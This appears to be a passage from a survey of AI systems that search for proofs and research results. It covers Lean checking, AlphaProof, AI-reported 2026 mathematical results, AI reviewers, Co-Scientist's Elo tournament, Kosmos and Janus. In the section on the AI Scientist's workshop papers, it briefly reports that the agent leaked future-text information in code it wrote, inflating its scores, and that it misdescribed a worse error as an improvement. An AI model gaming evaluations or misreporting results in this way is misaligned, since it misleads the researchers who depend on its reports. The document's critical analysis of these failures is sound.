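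One way to prove the statement "if P then Q, or if Q then P" is to derive it from the axioms of logic, one rule at a time. Another is to use a truth table, which is not a step in the original logic. P and Q can be true or false in only four combinations. "If P then Q" fails only when P is true and Q is false, and in that case "if Q then P" holds, so the whole statement is always true. Simon also mentions proofs that borrow an idea from the proof of a different theorem.

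The theorem provers of 1973 usually failed on difficult theorems, and people said they lacked ingenuity. Simon replied that ingenuity, "whatever it is, generally requires violating Condition 4", the condition about knowledge. He did not think this was specifically human, since some programs of the time could already use analogies. But the need to violate Condition 4 means that a perfect checker is not enough to make finding a proof a well-structured problem.

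### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the recent work uses a proof checker called Lean and its library Mathlib, a large collection of formalized definitions and theorems. In Lean, a statement defines a type of object, and a proof is an object of that type. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for instance, one writes a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the small core program that everything else depends on, verifies that the function has the right type.

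People rarely write these objects directly. They use commands called tactics, which change a list of goals that remain to be proved. A proof that there is always a prime number greater than n could go like this:

1. The only goal is to find a prime greater than n.
2. A tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For n = 4, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5.
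3. Another tactic offers p as the answer. There are now two goals, that p is prime and that p is greater than n.
4. A theorem from Mathlib settles the first of these.
5. For the second, suppose p is at most n. Then p divides n! as well as n! + 1, so it also divides their difference, which is 1. No prime does that.

When no goals remain, Lean has assembled a complete proof for the kernel to check.

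A proof checker's kernel rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects an empty file, so a search can't use the result to see which failed proofs are closer to complete. In hexagon packing, by contrast, a side of 3.93 scores better than a side of 3.94, so a search can detect even a small improvement and build on it.

Counting the remaining goals does not solve this. In the proof above, the count rises from one to two at step 3, although the proof is going well. If the solver had offered n + 1 as the prime instead, the goal that n + 1 is greater than n would be proved at once, leaving only the goal that n + 1 is prime. But this is false for n = 3, so the proof with fewer goals cannot be completed.

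Blind search is hopeless except for very short proofs. With 30 plausible tactics at each step, there are about 3.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> possible sequences of 20 tactics. Narrowing the choice to two tactics at each step would leave about a million. A proof search therefore needs a *proxy evaluator*, a score that is learned or easy to compute and replaces a test that is hard to run or unavailable. In proof search, this score has to estimate how promising an unfinished proof is.

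A proof checker can help produce such an estimate by supplying the reward for training a model. It can also give feedback while a system searches for a particular proof, or just check a proof the system found by other means.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a neural network reads the current goals, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. The network learned to make this estimate from the results of Lean's checks. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean, applies the network to each new set of goals, and concentrates on the branches that look closest to completion.

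Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. Suppose one split leaves parts that need 3 and 5 more tactics, while another leaves two parts that need 4 each. Both need eight in total, but the first scores −5 and the second −4, so the scoring favors even splits.

AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib. The main stage needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Bad translations did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that is good for practice.

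For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before returning to the original. When Lean accepts a proof of an easier variant, the network can learn from it, which partly makes up for the lack of credit for incomplete proofs.

The table shows how many non-geometry problems AlphaProof solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

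| Method | Average computing per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU days | 58.3% |

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems and failed on the other two, both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Each of the three solutions took two to three days. With a separate geometry system, it reached a silver medallist's score. Experts wrote the formal statements by hand. Some problems required finding an unknown answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, so there was at first no statement to prove. Another model, Gemini, generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

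### Error messages as feedback

AlphaProof's network receives the goals that Lean returns after each tactic. A general-purpose language model can also use an error message to diagnose a mistake and rewrite that part of the proof, so a failed attempt gives it more information than the verdict alone.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AlphaProof Nexus, which uses this feedback in an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's. The candidates are proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but may still have gaps marked "sorry" (*OEIS Open*, 2026). Language models edit sketches from a shared population in response to Lean's messages, and they can pass a single gap to AlphaProof. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps and passes a final validation. Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician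 Paul Erdős.

The evolutionary part may not be necessary. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave one language model a Lean file and a few tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments of a proof. After every edit, Lean returns the errors and the remaining goals. If the finished proof fails, the model writes down what it learned and continues from the same file. It gets no instructions on how to divide up the problem. On five open Erdős problems, this loop got better results for its cost than the full Nexus system using the same language model. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

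Simple methods also did well against systems related to AlphaEvolve in the comparisons described earlier, but Moalla and colleagues found that the quality of the feedback made a large difference. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in an older loop but overtook it in h1 at the same budget. Persistence also mattered, as successful attempts took up to 1,123 rounds of revision. Even so, h1 settled only eight of the 236 open problems the team tried.

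### From a construction to a formal proof

Systems that use scores to search and systems that write proofs can also work in sequence. AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya construction, described earlier, still needed a proof that it works for every prime of the right kind.

Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, which derived a formula for the set's size and a proof in ordinary language. They compared the formula with the sizes of the sets for several primes. For p = 13, the formula gives exactly 697 points, so a single wrong term would probably have shown up. AlphaProof then translated the proof into Lean. This worked because the argument was long but fairly elementary, and Mathlib already contained all the results the proof relied on.

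Neither check worked in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof used elliptic curves, a much more advanced subject, and was too hard for AlphaProof. The formula also gave the size only up to an error of the order of p<sup>3/2</sup>, so there was no exact number to compare. For p = 13, its exact terms add up to about 4,991 and p<sup>3/2</sup> is about 47, but the error could be an unknown multiple of 47, so counts of 4,950 and 5,040 would both fit. The researchers therefore had to read the argument themselves.

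### What did the checker do in 2026?

AI systems solved far harder problems in 2026, and most of the major results now have a Lean proof. A Lean proof shows that a result is correct, but not how anyone found it.

The order of events is clearest for ten results that OpenAI published in August. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal model found the solutions, people used it to write them up, and it then formalized them. The order was similar in October for the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and limits how sharply waves can focus. It implies, in every dimension, the original form of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about lines in ordinary space. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models found the proof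 on October 18 and put it into Lean the next day.

The Riemann hypothesis also seems to have been proved before the proof was formalized. The hypothesis is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, dates the proof to November 20 and credits Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with internal Claude models. The *Math* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI lists a Lean proof among its early December headlines.

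For the other large results, the public record does not show whether Lean guided the search:

- **Navier–Stokes.** In September, OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it. They took 88 hours, though Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, points to the human research that came before and the dispute over credit that followed.
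- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** This said that no algorithm can solve the logic problem 3-SAT without taking exponential time in the worst case. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof. Anthropic published its own refutation and says an internal Claude model found the main algorithm on October 16 with no human input.
- **Quantum Yang–Mills theory.** In October, OpenAI proved that the theory behind the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, notes that this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.
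- **Matrix multiplication.** The upper bound of 9/4 on the exponent, mentioned earlier, dates from October. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that a Lean version covers the exponent.

Even when we know the dates of a proof and its formalization, Lean may have contributed earlier. A model that finishes a proof on Sunday and formalizes it on Monday may have tested parts of it in Lean the week before, or may have learned to reason partly from Lean's feedback during training.

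A larger release suggests that a system can find proofs without completing them in Lean. On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says almost all of them came from one agent with one prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. They counted three proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn and 14 that it had repaired within four days of the release.

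Informal proofs by AI had a much worse record not long before. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions to Erdős problems were meaningfully correct. Feng and colleagues, who ran the grading, found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but many answered an unintended reading of the problem. A checker could save experts from reading the flawed proofs, but experts would still have to judge whether the rest answer the right question. OpenAI presumably chose which results to publish, so the two error rates are not comparable. Still, the checker seems to have become less necessary for finding proofs while remaining very useful for confirming them.

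### Tricks from other fields

The October results are also relevant to Simon's doubts about ingenuity. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer recognizes the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

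This is very close to Simon's description of ingenuity as knowledge from another space. Nobody had to tell the model that ergodic theory might be relevant. A language model has read much of the mathematical literature, and Lean accepts an argument from any branch of mathematics if the solver can formalize it. Finding a proof is a better-structured problem for a solver like this than it was for the programs of 1973, although the rules of logic are the same.

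It still does not satisfy Simon's condition, read literally. Training fixes the material the model can use, but nobody can list the analogies it might draw. Sauer's trick was also already in the literature, so a proof that required inventing a new concept would be a harder test.

### Does AI mainly find constructions?

In August, Gowers (2026) pointed out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models find proofs of difficult statements as well as constructions. He was considering the view that AI is good at constructions, including counterexamples to conjectures, and weaker at general proofs. That view was a natural conclusion to draw from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which made their discoveries by producing objects such as cap sets and packings.

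The counts since then support Gowers. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%.

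Famous problems probably attract more computing power than obscure ones, so the first figure is weak evidence about mathematics in general. The success rate was also modest, at about 6% of the problems tried. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved.

A list of headline results still contains many constructions, because counterexamples are only one kind. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the upper bound of 9/4 are both algorithms. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a certain flow exists, and the Yang–Mills proof shows that a theory exists. The Riemann hypothesis, local smoothing and the lower bound of 9/4, however, are general claims.

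But an ordinary evaluator could not have confirmed these constructions by running them. Timing a 3-SAT algorithm on a million inputs measures its speed only on those inputs, while the hypothesis concerns the worst case as inputs grow without limit. Similarly, a simulation can show a fluid moving very fast but not infinitely fast. The new systems therefore had to prove that their constructions work. AlphaEvolve's record of finding objects probably reflects the limits of its evaluators, which could score only objects, more than the limits of language models.

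### Is it the right statement?

A checker compares a proof with a formal statement, so it cannot detect when the statement differs from what people meant. Suppose somebody formalizes Goldbach's conjecture but omits the words "above 2". The formal statement is then that every even number is the sum of two primes. A system can immediately and correctly refute this with the counterexample 2, but the refutation has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture.

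Moalla and colleagues ran into several cases like this. Their system produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved more than twenty years ago, because the formal version was missing a hypothesis. Such mistakes are equivalent to a missing requirement in an evaluator, and a search tends to find them because a faulty statement is often much easier to prove or disprove than the real one. The final validator in h1 rejects proofs that change the statement, add assumptions or leave gaps, but it takes the original statement as given.

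Working out which question each proof answers becomes a large job when there are many submissions. The website Left to Solve invites people to set their AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems, and media coverage on December 1 put the number solved at 2,616. According to a critical blog post, Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), thousands of submissions that passed the mechanical check still need human judgment, and many turned out to address the wrong question.

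Sometimes even the original question is unclear. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects them, worked out the most sensible version of each. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI solution settled one version of that problem when nobody was sure that version was the intended one. Mathematicians considered the problem solved only after further work with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system that writes Lean proofs.

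Statements are easier to check in some subjects than in others. One of OpenAI's October results, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, has a formal statement of only nine lines. It uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for error. A number theorist can read it in a few minutes.

For quantum Yang–Mills theory, by contrast, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, asks for a theory that satisfies certain axioms. A formal version has to define a quantum field, state the axioms, and ensure that the theory is the one physicists mean rather than a trivial object that fits. A mistake in any of these definitions could result in a correct proof of a less interesting statement. This is probably the main reason that five outside experts reviewed a proof that a computer had already checked. They accepted it in November. Lean does not check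 attribution, and in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

### What does a formal proof explain?

Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as it would a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its verdict doesn't show which theorems are worth having. It also doesn't reward good definitions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a favourite theorem from their own papers that takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Most of the value was in the preliminaries, which a checker treats as given. Bessis quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

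A formal proof can be hard to learn from. The first full solution to Erdős problem 728 existed only in Lean. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and the published account explains the simpler version in ordinary language. The longest proof from h1's successful attempts was 7,124 lines.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects mathematicians to find some if they come to understand the new ideas in them. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that mathematicians who worked with the system said even its failed proof attempts also improved their understanding. Lean had checked everything except the marked gaps, so they could go straight to the part that was still difficult.

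Mathematicians have kept working on results after Lean accepted them. Fortnow reports that simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis appeared within days of OpenAI's. The simpler refutations made it easier to see why the hypothesis is false, though they did not make the result more certain.

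## What do research agents use when no exact score exists?

Lean can check a proof of any formally stated theorem, but no program can check whether a paper is worth publishing or whether a drug will slow a leukaemia. Research agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several stages of research, work on questions that no program can check. Farahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish these agents from systems like AlphaEvolve because people or experiments judge the agents' results. Those judgments are slow, and an agent makes hundreds of choices before it has a result to judge, so it needs a faster way to tell better work from worse.

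### An AI reviewer for AI-written papers

An *AI judge* is a language model that grades or ranks work that has no exact test. Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer, built one for the AI Scientist, a system that writes complete machine learning papers. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced the system, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version.

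The AI Scientist proposes ideas within a field that the user names and drops those too similar to published work. It then programs and runs the experiments and writes up the results. Since the experiments run on a computer, each one produces numbers, such as an error rate on test images. But a language model chooses which numbers to measure, right after it proposes the idea, and a good number does not guarantee an interesting paper. So at the end of each stage of experiments, another model reviews all the branches and picks one to continue.

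The finished paper goes to the Automated Reviewer. A language model fills in the review form used by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision. It writes five independent reviews this way, then combines them into a final decision.

Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on past submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its decisions. For comparison, they used a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. They treated one committee's decisions as correct and measured how well the other's matched them.

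| | Second human committee | Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers that it accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it rejected | 52% | 17% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. By this measure the reviewer is as good as people, as Yamada and colleagues conclude, but it accepts more bad papers and rejects fewer good ones. Suppose 32 of 100 papers deserve acceptance, which is about ICLR's usual share. The Automated Reviewer would accept 27 of them along with 35 of the other 68, so most of its acceptances would be wrong. The human committee would accept 15 good papers and 12 bad ones. An agent that writes many papers and keeps those its reviewer accepts would therefore keep many bad ones. Choosing the highest-scoring papers among them would also select for the reviewer's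 errors.

The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers came from different conferences. The standard is also unreliable, since a second committee rejected more than half of the papers that the first accepted.

The wording of the prompt greatly affects the verdicts. In a separate test, the reviewer accepted 45% of the rejected papers and turned down 15% of the accepted ones with the standard prompt. When told to accept if uncertain, it accepted 88% of the rejected papers. When told to reject if uncertain, it accepted 18% of the rejected papers but turned down 41% of the accepted ones. The choice of model made as much difference. GPT-4o turned down 88% of the accepted papers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned down 3% and accepted 74% of the rejected ones.

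Accuracy alone hides such differences. The automated reviewer in *The AI Scientist* reached 70% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. But most submissions are rejected, so a program that rejected every paper would have been right 65% of the time on the older papers in the later study.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) also has a model write the reviewer's prompt, tailored to the task at the start of each run. For a question in epidemiology, the prompt might stress causal rigour. The system saves the prompt so that people can inspect it, which is sensible because one added instruction can double the acceptance rate for bad papers. It also turns the reviewer off while the agent explores a dataset and back on when the agent tests a specific hypothesis.

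### Three papers at a workshop

Human reviewers have also judged the AI Scientist's papers. In 2025, with the organizers' consent, the team submitted three to an ICLR workshop on negative results. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45%. The organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned from the start. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance.

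The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, and the Automated Reviewer rated them the same way. When the team adjusted the reviewer's prompt to workshop standards, it rated one paper above the bar, the one the human reviewers had liked. A random pick would have matched theirs a third of the time, so this is little evidence of the Automated Reviewer's accuracy.

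The successful paper tested whether a training penalty would help a neural network handle new arithmetic expressions, and reported that it did not. When the team examined the code, it found that about 57% of the test expressions were also in the training data, because the program had generated both sets at random without checking for duplicates. This overlap undermines a study of how networks handle new expressions, but a reviewer who reads only the paper is unlikely to notice it. The human reviewers mostly criticized the motivation for the penalty and the narrow range of experiments. The Automated Reviewer also reads only the finished paper, and Yamada and colleagues suggest giving it the experiment logs as well.

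Other papers contained errors that a careful reader could catch. One described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". In some language modelling experiments, the system let information about later text leak into its predictions, which made the scores look impressive. This was an evaluator exploit, and the agent had written the code that the score depended on.

No person edited the three papers, but people chose the workshop, and with it the general subject. They selected three of 161 ideas, and for each idea they kept one of 6 to 16 experimental attempts and one of 6 to 24 drafts. They also checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code did what the paper claimed, and whether the formatting was right. As Yamada and colleagues point out, the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with many others. But somebody would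 then have had to find them. A paper cost only about $10 to $15 with the earlier version of the system, so finding the good papers may well cost more than producing them.

They also used the Automated Reviewer to measure progress, and found that papers scored higher with newer models and with more experiments. The trend is statistically strong, but the scores all come from one AI judge. The workshop is a more independent test, but it covered only three papers.

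### How Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses

A judge can compare two pieces of work without setting a standard for what is good enough. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that ranks scientific hypotheses this way. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and several agents built on Google's Gemini models divide up the work. One proposes hypotheses, another reviews them using web search, and a third runs a tournament between them. A fourth combines and revises the top-ranked hypotheses, and each new version must compete in the tournament too. Another agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

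The process resembles AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search, but it uses matches instead of an evaluator. In a match, the model compares two hypotheses and picks the better one. For high-ranked hypotheses, it first simulates a debate between scientists.

The results feed into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. If one hypothesis leads another by d points, the system expects it to win this share of their matches:

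1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

With a lead of 200 points, the leader should win 1/(1 + 10<sup>−0.5</sup>), or about 76%, of its matches. After each match, both ratings change in proportion to how surprising the result was. With a step size of 32, a common choice in chess, the leader gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat.

Ratings are calculated only from the judge's decisions. Suppose the judge always chooses the hypothesis with more technical vocabulary. The most technical hypothesis will get the highest rating, and that rating will predict its later matches perfectly. More matches reduce the effect of luck but not of the judge's taste. Ratings also depend on the competition, so the best of fifty poor ideas can have a very high rating.

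Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings across 203 research goals rose as Co-Scientist used more computing time, with no sign of levelling off. They state that the ratings are "not based on independent ground truth", and they ran several checks on how far the judge can be trusted.

The most favourable check used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. The judge's preferences therefore match correctness to some extent, at least on questions that experts have already answered.

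A test closer to real research used findings from recent biology preprints, which the model could not have seen in training. It measured how well the reviewing agent's scores separated correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. With ordinary reviews, the probability that a correct hypothesis scored higher than an incorrect one was 0.521, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding the list of recurring criticisms raised this to 0.597, which is still weak.

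Other faults had simple remedies. The reviewing agent gave ideas from published papers an average novelty score of 6.1 out of 10 without a web search and 2.4 with one. In matches with a simple prompt, the judge tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second, but the simulated debate almost removed this bias.

Human experts' assessments of Co-Scientist were less favorable than the ratings. The experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems for 11 research goals without knowing which system produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a random order would give every system an average of 2.5. The experts gave its hypotheses 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Four AI judges also preferred Co-Scientist, though two of them were Gemini models and might share its preferences.

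### From the tournament to the laboratory

The strongest evidence about Co-Scientist comes from laboratory tests, because their results do not depend on a judge's taste. Most of these tests were part of a search for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. With 2,300 drugs and 34 types of cancer, Co-Scientist had 78,200 possible pairs to consider, far too many to test in a laboratory. Oncologists chose five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions for this leukaemia for testing on cancer cells.

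| Suggestions | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologists' choice of leukaemia drugs | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia | 3 | 1 |
| Combinations of two or three drugs | 7 | 6 in at least one of two cell lines, 2 in both |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | 3 | 2 |

"Worked" means only that a drug slowed cell growth in a dish, that drugs in a combination strengthened each other's effect, or that a drug reduced scarring in a small model of liver tissue.

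KIRA6 was the one success among the untried drugs, but its result needs careful interpretation. A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved growth in one line of leukaemia cells, while it took 180 nanomolar to do the same in a line of non-cancerous cells, so some doses could harm the cancer and spare healthy cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, and raising the dose enough to slow them would affect the non-cancerous cells first. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may suit only certain subtypes of the disease.

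Binimetinib, one of the oncologists' first five drugs, was effective at very low concentrations in cell tests, but an earlier trial in patients with relapsed leukaemia had found little benefit. Co-Scientist proposed giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead, and the cell tests can't show whether that would work.

It is also hard to tell how much the tournament contributed. Experts chose the drugs for laboratory testing from only the highly ranked suggestions, so nobody knows how a drug from the middle of the ranking would have done. Including a few low-ranked drugs would have taken some laboratory time but would have tested whether higher-ranked drugs do better.

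One test compared Co-Scientist's output with an unpublished finding. A group of microbiologists had discovered how certain pieces of DNA that carry genes for antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked for an explanation. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding, that the DNA spreads by using the tails of many different viruses. Because the finding was unpublished, this is better evidence than rediscovering something in the literature. However, the microbiologists had picked a question they knew was answerable and worth answering.

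In the leukaemia study, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal for the drug combinations and about three hours choosing which ones to test. The other studies took similar amounts of human time. In those few hours, people made most of the decisions about what to look for and what to believe.

### Where Kosmos makes its mistakes

Other agents check hypotheses against data that a laboratory has already collected. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) presents a system that takes a dataset and a broad research objective from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. In each cycle, it starts up to ten tasks to analyse the data or search the literature, then adds the results to a shared record and uses that record to plan the next cycle. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Robin, an earlier system by the same developers, also alternated between literature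 and data, mainly to find new treatments, but its agents shared much less of what they had found.

Every statement in a Kosmos report cites either a paper or the code behind an analysis, so a reader can trace it. To measure accuracy, scientists checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They had to reproduce each result or find support for it themselves.

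| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

Judging from the percentages, only 19 of the statements were interpretations, and 11 of those were accurate. With so few interpretations, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths.

Some drop is expected because an interpretation depends on several other claims. If it relies on two analyses and one claim from the literature, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is only 60% (0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821). But an interpretation can also claim more than its premises support, even when they are correct, as one of the reported runs shows.

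In that run, Kosmos received measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which had been cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury, and had to explain the protection. Its analysis agreed almost perfectly with the original researchers' then-unpublished analysis. Like them, it concluded that the cold brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out that the brains were making these molecules from scratch. The data could not support this step because they showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it. This problem would not have caused an error in the code, so noticing it takes knowledge of what such measurements can show.

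Collaborating scientists estimated that a full run did the equivalent of 6.14 months of their own work. Mitchener and colleagues calculated 4.1 months, or roughly 700 hours, by allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each of about 166 analyses. Both figures measure effort saved, not the value of the findings. The scientists also reported that the number of valuable findings grew with the length of the run, but people had to decide which findings were valuable, just as they had chosen the dataset and the objective.

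### When a physical measurement is the score

Kosmos can't order a new experiment when its data run out, but an automated laboratory could supply one. A model would propose a recipe, robots would mix it, and an instrument would return a number that serves as the score. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have applied this idea to cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a tube with machinery taken from cells. The task suits the method because the desired result is a quantity that an instrument can measure. Gottweis et al. and Yamada et al. both name automated laboratories as a next step for their systems.

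A measurement like this fully qualifies as an evaluator because it returns a score without human help. It differs from AlphaEvolve's evaluators mainly in being slower. In the leukaemia drug-combination tests, the cells spent 72 to 96 hours with the drugs before anyone could measure the effect. Robots can test many mixtures at once, but they can't make the cells respond faster. A search that needs 100 rounds, each building on the last, would take at least 300 days. Automation therefore helps more with trying many candidates in parallel than with the long series of small improvements that evolutionary search depends on.

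People still have to decide what the instrument should measure. Protein yield is a reasonable score if the goal is to make more of the protein, but the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish is a much less direct measure of whether a patient will live longer.

### Proxy evaluators that change during the search

When each real test is slow, a research agent can use a quick prediction of the result to choose which candidates to test. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how much test times vary. A computer takes less than a thousandth of a second to check AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications. Charging and discharging a battery a hundred times for an early indication of its lifetime takes about four days. A detailed simulation of light in a small cavity takes about ten hours, so simulating 8,000 candidates would take one machine about nine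 years.

A proxy evaluator that never changes will eventually mislead a search. Liu and colleagues show this with a protein that glows green. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search. As the search moved to variants less like those in the training data, the predicted brightness rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

Their system, Janus, keeps revising its proxies:

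1. A language model writes several proxy evaluators as short programs, using what it knows about the subject. One for battery charging might estimate the peak temperature and the wear on the battery.
2. Janus adjusts the constants in each program to fit the real results so far. It prefers programs that pick out the best candidates, even if they are inaccurate about mediocre ones.
3. A language model proposes new candidates, as in AlphaEvolve, and the proxies score them.
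4. The most promising candidates get a real test, with some preference for those that are unusual or hard to predict. Occasionally Janus tests a candidate that no proxy has ranked, in case all of them share the same mistake.
5. Only a candidate that has passed a real test can count as a record or serve as a parent for new ones. The result also goes into the data for revising the proxies.

Under the last rule, a bad proxy can waste tests but can't produce a false record. This approach also includes unranked tests, unlike the leukaemia study, which tested only its favoured candidates in the laboratory.

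Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a similar search that had no proxies. The table shows how many real tests each needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without proxies eventually achieved.

| Task | Without proxies | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Charging a battery quickly | 82 | 32 |
| Managing a queue of network traffic | 222 | 100 |
| Separating two colours of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
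| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%, though it ranged from 17% to 83%, and each result comes from only three runs. Janus also used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens for each real test, which is worthwhile only if the tests are expensive. With a weaker language model, Janus trailed the simpler search for much of the battery task but finished ahead.

In another comparison, Liu and colleagues asked a language model to score each candidate directly, after showing it up to 50 earlier candidates with their results. This judge did worse than Janus over the course of the search on all five tasks and used about eight times as many tokens. The model's knowledge seems to be more useful when expressed as a program whose constants the system can fit to data.

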